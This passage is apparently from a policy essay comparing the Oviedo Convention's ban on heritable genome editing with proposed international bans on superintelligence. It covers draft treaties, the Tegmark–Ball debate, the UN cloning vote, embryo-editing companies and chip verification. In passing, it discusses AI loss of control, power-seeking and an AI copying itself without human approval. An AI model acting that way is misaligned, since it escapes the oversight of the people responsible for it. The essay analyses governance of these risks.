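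The draft treaty on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would forbid much more than Article 13 does. Its Article I bars states from developing superintelligence, or seeking to, "by any means". Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence, states must also prevent activities that "materially advance" towards it, even if the developer is aiming at something else. The ban therefore extends to ordinary AI research, whereas Article 13 does not restrict research on embryos that stay in the laboratory. The treaty would also deny non-members the chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, while the Oviedo Convention imposes no requirements on states outside it.

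The draft's preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", so it bases the ban on risk, and it cites arms control as its precedent. The Future of Life Institute's statement is more explicit about when a ban could end. It calls for the prohibition to remain until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". Evidence could satisfy the first condition, but the public could withhold its support for any reason, including concern for dignity.

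The signatories object to superintelligence for different reasons. According to Tegmark, the former US military chief Mike Mullen saw loss of control as a threat to national security, while religious leaders objected on grounds of human dignity. Proof that superintelligence could be controlled would address Mullen's concern but not the religious leaders' objection.

### Ball's objections and Tegmark's replies

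In Shapira's podcast debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark defended the statement against Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the US government's AI Action Plan. Ball's main objection was that a law would have to define superintelligence, and any workable definition would also cover systems that people want. He described an AI that had largely solved mathematics, sped up many sciences, and was better than any human at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would necessarily be dangerous.

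He also argued that researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. A ban would then need an exception for an approved group, which would hold a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. Article 13 avoids this problem because any laboratory with the required approval may study edited embryos. Allowing AI research on similar terms would mean trusting each laboratory to contain what it built.

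Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. Drug regulators require a company to measure a drug's benefits and harms, and independent experts decide whether to approve it, without a list of the birth defects it must not cause. The law could likewise require an AI company to show that its system would not help terrorists make biological weapons or overthrow the government. He said the statement was deliberately vague. The public agreed that child pornography should be illegal before the law defined it, and he hoped the same would happen with superintelligence.

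Ball was right that this was a licensing system and no longer a ban. The change weakens the comparison with cloning, because nobody can get a licence to clone a person by showing that it is safe. However, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that the practical difference may be small for now. It says that developers of today's language models could "probably" not prove that their systems will stay within a strict limit. A regulator that insisted on proof would then be imposing a temporary ban without defining superintelligence.

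Ball also worried that, under licensing, regulators asked to prevent a catastrophe would face pressure to consider job losses too, and that established industries could use the regulators to block useful systems. Tegmark agreed that this could happen and proposed initially requiring only a quantitative case that a system would not overthrow the government.

Much of their disagreement is about probability. Ball put the chance that AI takes control and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%, and Tegmark put the chance of losing control without regulation above 90%. The burdens of a licensing system are hard to justify if Ball's figure is right. But if Tegmark is right, it makes no sense to wait for harm and then sue the company, and Ball conceded that lawsuits can't remedy extinction.

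### Banning a use and banning a capability

The closest AI counterpart to Article 13 may be a much more modest law, the European Union's ban on AI "nudification" apps, which turn pictures of people into fake nude images. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. AI image generation remains legal, just as genome editing does, and the law bans only this one use of it. Officials can examine what an app produces without predicting what a future system might be able to do.

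A ban on superintelligence would forbid creating a capability, whatever its owner meant to do with it. The behavioural red lines described in the OECD site's article instead require developers to design systems that will not do certain things even when a user tells them to. Some of these red lines are much easier to define than others. "Power-seeking" is hard to define because an AI system may acquire computing power or information for a harmless task. But an AI system copying itself without human approval is an identifiable event, and a treaty could define it almost as exactly as the 1998 protocol on human cloning defines a clone.

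## Whether the genome ban has held and whether AI is comparable

Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention binds 31 of the Council of Europe's 46 members. Older accounts give 29 or 30 because Andorra and Armenia, the only states to join since France in 2011, ratified the Convention in 2023 and October 2025 respectively. The entry *Convention on human rights and biomedicine* in the Dutch government's treaty database still listed 31 Parties in July 2026.

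Six members have signed without ratifying: Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and Ukraine. Nine have never signed, including Germany and the United Kingdom, so France is the only Party among the Council's four largest economies. No non-member state has signed, according to the Council of Europe's chart.

Britain is usually said to have stayed out of the treaty because it is too strict, and Germany because it is too lax. British law lets scientists create embryos for research under licence, which Article 18 forbids. Britain could have dealt with that conflict through a reservation, so the conflict can't fully explain an absence of 29 years. German critics objected mainly to Article 17, which in exceptional cases allows research on people who cannot consent and will not benefit from it. Neither objection concerns heritable genome modification, which both countries restrict under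 their own laws. Germany made altering human germline cells a crime in its Embryo Protection Act of 1990, before the Oviedo Convention existed.

### The cloning treaty that the UN did not adopt

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning, meaning the creation of cloned babies. Hardly any government defended the practice, and that December the UN General Assembly set up a committee to consider a treaty. Governments then disagreed over whether the treaty should also ban cloning embryos for research.

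By 2003 there were two rival proposals. Costa Rica, the United States, Italy, Spain and some forty other states wanted to prohibit all human cloning. Belgium and thirteen others, including Britain, China and Japan, wanted to ban reproductive cloning and let each state decide whether to allow cloning for research. *Germline genome editing* (Kaan, Xafis and colleagues, 2021) explains that many states opposed to the wider ban had scientists whose work it would have stopped, while religious views drove other governments' positions.

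Neither proposal came to a vote. On 6 November 2003 Iran, acting for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the debate for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. The Assembly returned to the subject a year later but settled for a declaration, which it adopted on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

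The declaration asks states to prohibit "all forms of human cloning inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". A government that considers research cloning compatible with human dignity can read this as permission to continue. Despite this leeway, France voted against the text, while Germany voted for it. States already bound by the Oviedo Convention also split, with Hungary, Portugal and Slovakia in favour and Denmark, Spain and the Czech Republic against.

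The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites this declaration as having established a global norm. A norm against cloning babies exists, but the vote is poor evidence for it, since many of the states that voted no also opposed cloning babies. Governments that agreed on this point still failed to ban the practice because some of them insisted that the same treaty ban a second, disputed act. A proposal to prohibit superintelligence together with much ordinary AI research could fail in the same way.

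### The record since 1997

The first known births from edited embryos took place in China, which the treaty does not bind. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui, the scientist responsible, to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. China had no specific offence for what he had done, so in 2021 it made implanting edited or cloned embryos a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. The new law covers much of what Article 13 prohibits.

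No comparable birth is known in any Party. The nearest case is in Greece, where a woman gave birth to a boy in 2019 after doctors combined her nuclear DNA with a donor's mitochondria to treat her infertility. Only mothers pass on mitochondria, so the boy will not transmit the change. If the child had been a girl, Greece would have faced the dispute over the words "aim" and "descendants" directly.

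The bioethics committee's 2022 decision to leave Article 13 unchanged is weaker evidence of support for the ban than it appears. Schennach (2023) records in *Heritable genome editing in human beings* that the committee had set out to clarify the article "without revising its wording". The decision was therefore not an open test of support for the ban itself.

Schennach wanted European governments to commit themselves before that test came. His report to the Parliamentary Assembly argues for keeping the ban even if editing becomes safe, because future generations cannot consent and because therapy would open the way to enhancement. He was alarmed that scientists were becoming more open to heritable editing. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit on genome editing called for a moratorium. The organisers of the 2018 summit, where He Jiankui defended his experiment, said it was time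 to define a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its list of prohibited research to a new category, "currently not permitted".

Other scientists have since pushed back. In May 2025 three cell and gene therapy organizations, including the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, called for a ten-year international moratorium. They also estimated that understanding the risks would take "much more than a decade", according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). A moratorium is a smaller commitment than Article 13 because, as Kaan and colleagues point out, it ends by definition, either on a date or when a condition is met.

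### Companies that want to edit embryos

In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company then called Manhattan Project, the first to say publicly that it would try to produce gene-edited babies, according to NPR (2025). She said she wanted to do it "in the light, with transparency". At least three other ventures have appeared.

| Company | Aim | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Genomics (first called Manhattan Project) | Preventing inherited disease | United States; closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders |
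| Origin Genomics, Tie's next company | Correcting genes that cause severe inherited disease | United States only |
| Preventive | Finding out whether editing can safely prevent serious disease | United States; reportedly considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates |
| Bootstrap Bio | Editing embryos, with intelligence as part of its pitch | Considered Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras, for trials on adults |

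None of these places is in a state bound by the treaty. There is no sign that any of the companies wanted to work in Europe, so their absence is weak evidence that Article 13 kept them out. The companies have also not all chosen the most permissive law available. Origin Genomics promised at its launch to work under an independent ethics board in the United States, where starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is effectively illegal. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the company was still testing its technique on cells and hoping to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

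### What has restrained embryo editing

National bans cover many more countries than the treaty does. Schennach cites a 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues, which found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and none explicitly permitted it. The Oviedo Convention had 29 Parties at the time, so at least 46 of the 75 countries prohibited this without being bound by the treaty. Some may have copied its rule, but the survey cannot show how many.

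Technical risk would deter most doctors even without a law. Editing can change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, or change them in different ways. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so a good result doesn't prove the rest are sound. Older techniques also cut DNA in the wrong places. In one 2020 study that Undark cites, nearly nine in ten cells showed signs of such errors.

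This obstacle is shrinking. Researchers have used a newer method to reduce unintended insertions and deletions in body cells to fewer than one in 500 edits. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that scientists edited human embryos at the single-cell stage in June 2026. *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (The Irish Times, 2026) says a newer technique may now make engineered embryos possible.

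Medical demand for germline editing is small, because embryo testing already meets the needs of most couples at risk of passing on a disease. According to an analysis of 19 single-gene disorders cited by Undark, fewer than a dozen American births a year might benefit from editing. Up to 200 couples in India could be eligible because of one blood disorder, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa because of sickle cell disease. Max Berry, a co-founder of the company Nucleostream, told investors and scientists in 2025 that germline modification is only for enhancement and that most people in the room wanted a smarter baby. Many experts doubt that editing could deliver one, since large numbers of genes affect intelligence.

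Professional and private rules also restrict germline editing. The Broad Institute's licences for two of the newer editing methods forbid their use for human germline modification. Kaan and colleagues would rely mainly on gatekeepers of this kind, including journals, funders and fertility clinics, because they can adapt faster than a treaty. They expect a treaty to take so long to negotiate and ratify that science may have overtaken it, and they fear that researchers would move to countries with weaker rules.

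On this evidence, the Oviedo Convention seems to account for little of the restraint, because Parties and non-Parties have behaved in much the same way and the reasons not to edit apply to both. The treaty may matter more later, by making a ban harder to reverse. In the United States, the main barrier is a clause of about 100 words that Congress attaches to spending bills each year, and it could disappear if one year's bill left it out. A Party that wanted to allow edited babies would have to leave the Convention or persuade other governments to amend it. Nobody will know how much that matters until editing is safe enough for a European parliament to want it.

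### Money and military advantage

Tegmark's claim that the world has stopped "very profitable tech" describes heritable genome editing poorly. The medical market for it hardly exists, and the enhancement market depends on products nobody knows how to make. Governments that banned the technique gave up little revenue. AI, by contrast, already earns companies large sums, and each improvement tends to attract new customers.

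Military use also weakens the comparison between genome editing and AI. Schennach worries that states might engineer soldiers who need less sleep. But an army that tried would have to wait about eighteen years for the first of them to be old enough to serve, while it can put a new AI system to use within months.

Advocates of a ban have two good replies. The first is that states have given up things they valued, including biological and chemical weapons. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how often societies have held back a technology, partly because technologies that were never built are easy to overlook. The second is that a superintelligence that escaped control would be worthless to the company or army that built it, so self-interest favours restraint. This would persuade only governments that believe loss of control is likely. The drafters of Article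 13 never had to persuade anyone to accept a belief that would require giving up so much.

### Detection

Secret embryo editing is hard to detect. It can be done in an ordinary fertility laboratory, and Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded Preventive, estimated in 2024 that it might cost as little as a few thousand dollars. He Jiankui's experiment became public only after the twins were born. Governments control embryo editing mainly by licensing fertility clinics, which works where they inspect the clinics.

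Training the most advanced AI models currently requires thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Very few companies can make these chips, and they depend on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Inspectors would therefore have physical equipment to count. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, build on this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which they model on arms control between states that distrust each other. Governments would limit the scale of AI training, track the chips and verify what their owners use them for.

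Sceptics can answer that controlling chips solves only part of the problem, because better methods let developers get the same capability from less computing power. A limit that is safe today may be too high in a few years. Scher and colleagues accept that such advances could weaken their scheme. They would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer, but a few people developing an algorithm are about as hard to find as a few people editing an embryo. But for now, large training runs are easier to detect than edited embryos. An AI treaty would have to take its inspection system from arms control, since the Oviedo Convention has none.

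### Speed

The Oviedo Convention took more than nine years to go from a ministers' proposal to a treaty in force, while AI developers now release new models every few months. The 2024 AI Convention has also been slow. The EU ratified it only in May 2026, some 20 months after it opened for signature (Council of Europe, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, 2026), and its ratification alone does not bring the treaty into force.

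Slow procedure harmed Article 13 less than Kaan and colleagues' argument would suggest. Its drafters finished in 1996, sixteen years before scientists showed that CRISPR could edit genes, but the article covered the new method without amendment because it prohibits a result and names no technique. The protocol on cloning, ready within a year of the news about Dolly the sheep, also shows that governments can act fast when they already agree.

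An AI treaty could use similarly broad wording, but someone would then have to decide which systems count as superintelligence or come too close to it. If it used numerical limits instead, they would need frequent revision. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes to its annexes, which an AI treaty could copy. The Oviedo Convention has no equivalent, and its bioethics committee took about two years to clarify a few terms in Article 13.

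### Who has to join

Suppose a clinic in a country outside the treaty delivers a girl with one edited copy of a gene. If the edit has gone wrong, she and her descendants may suffer, but almost everyone in treaty countries such as France or Spain is as safe as before. Each of her children has an even chance of inheriting the edited copy, so if she has two, on average one will carry it. The edit spreads widely only if carriers tend to have more children than other people.

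People who regard the human genome as a common heritage would still count the birth as a wrong to everyone. Even by their standard, the treaty would remain useful, because a ban that covers 31 countries prevents abuses there whatever happens in Honduras.

Advocates of a ban on superintelligence believe that a single uncontrolled system anywhere would endanger everyone, including people in countries that obeyed a ban. If they are right, a ban with Oviedo's membership would be nearly useless. It would not include the United States and China, the two countries most likely to build such a system, and it would give companies a reason to move to countries outside it.

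Their best answer is that a ban needs to include only the states that can build superintelligence, and that controlling chips can keep that group small. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty would also keep unsupervised chips from countries that don't join. The Oviedo Convention has no comparable rule for non-members.

A sceptic such as Dean Ball, who thinks a deadly AI takeover is extremely unlikely, has little reason to accept controls on that scale. If most harm from AI comes from misuse that governments can police at home, a regional treaty could protect its members fairly well, as the Oviedo Convention does. The case for banning superintelligence depends on a danger that crosses borders, and the more serious that danger is, the less suitable a treaty confined to 31 European states is as a model for the ban.
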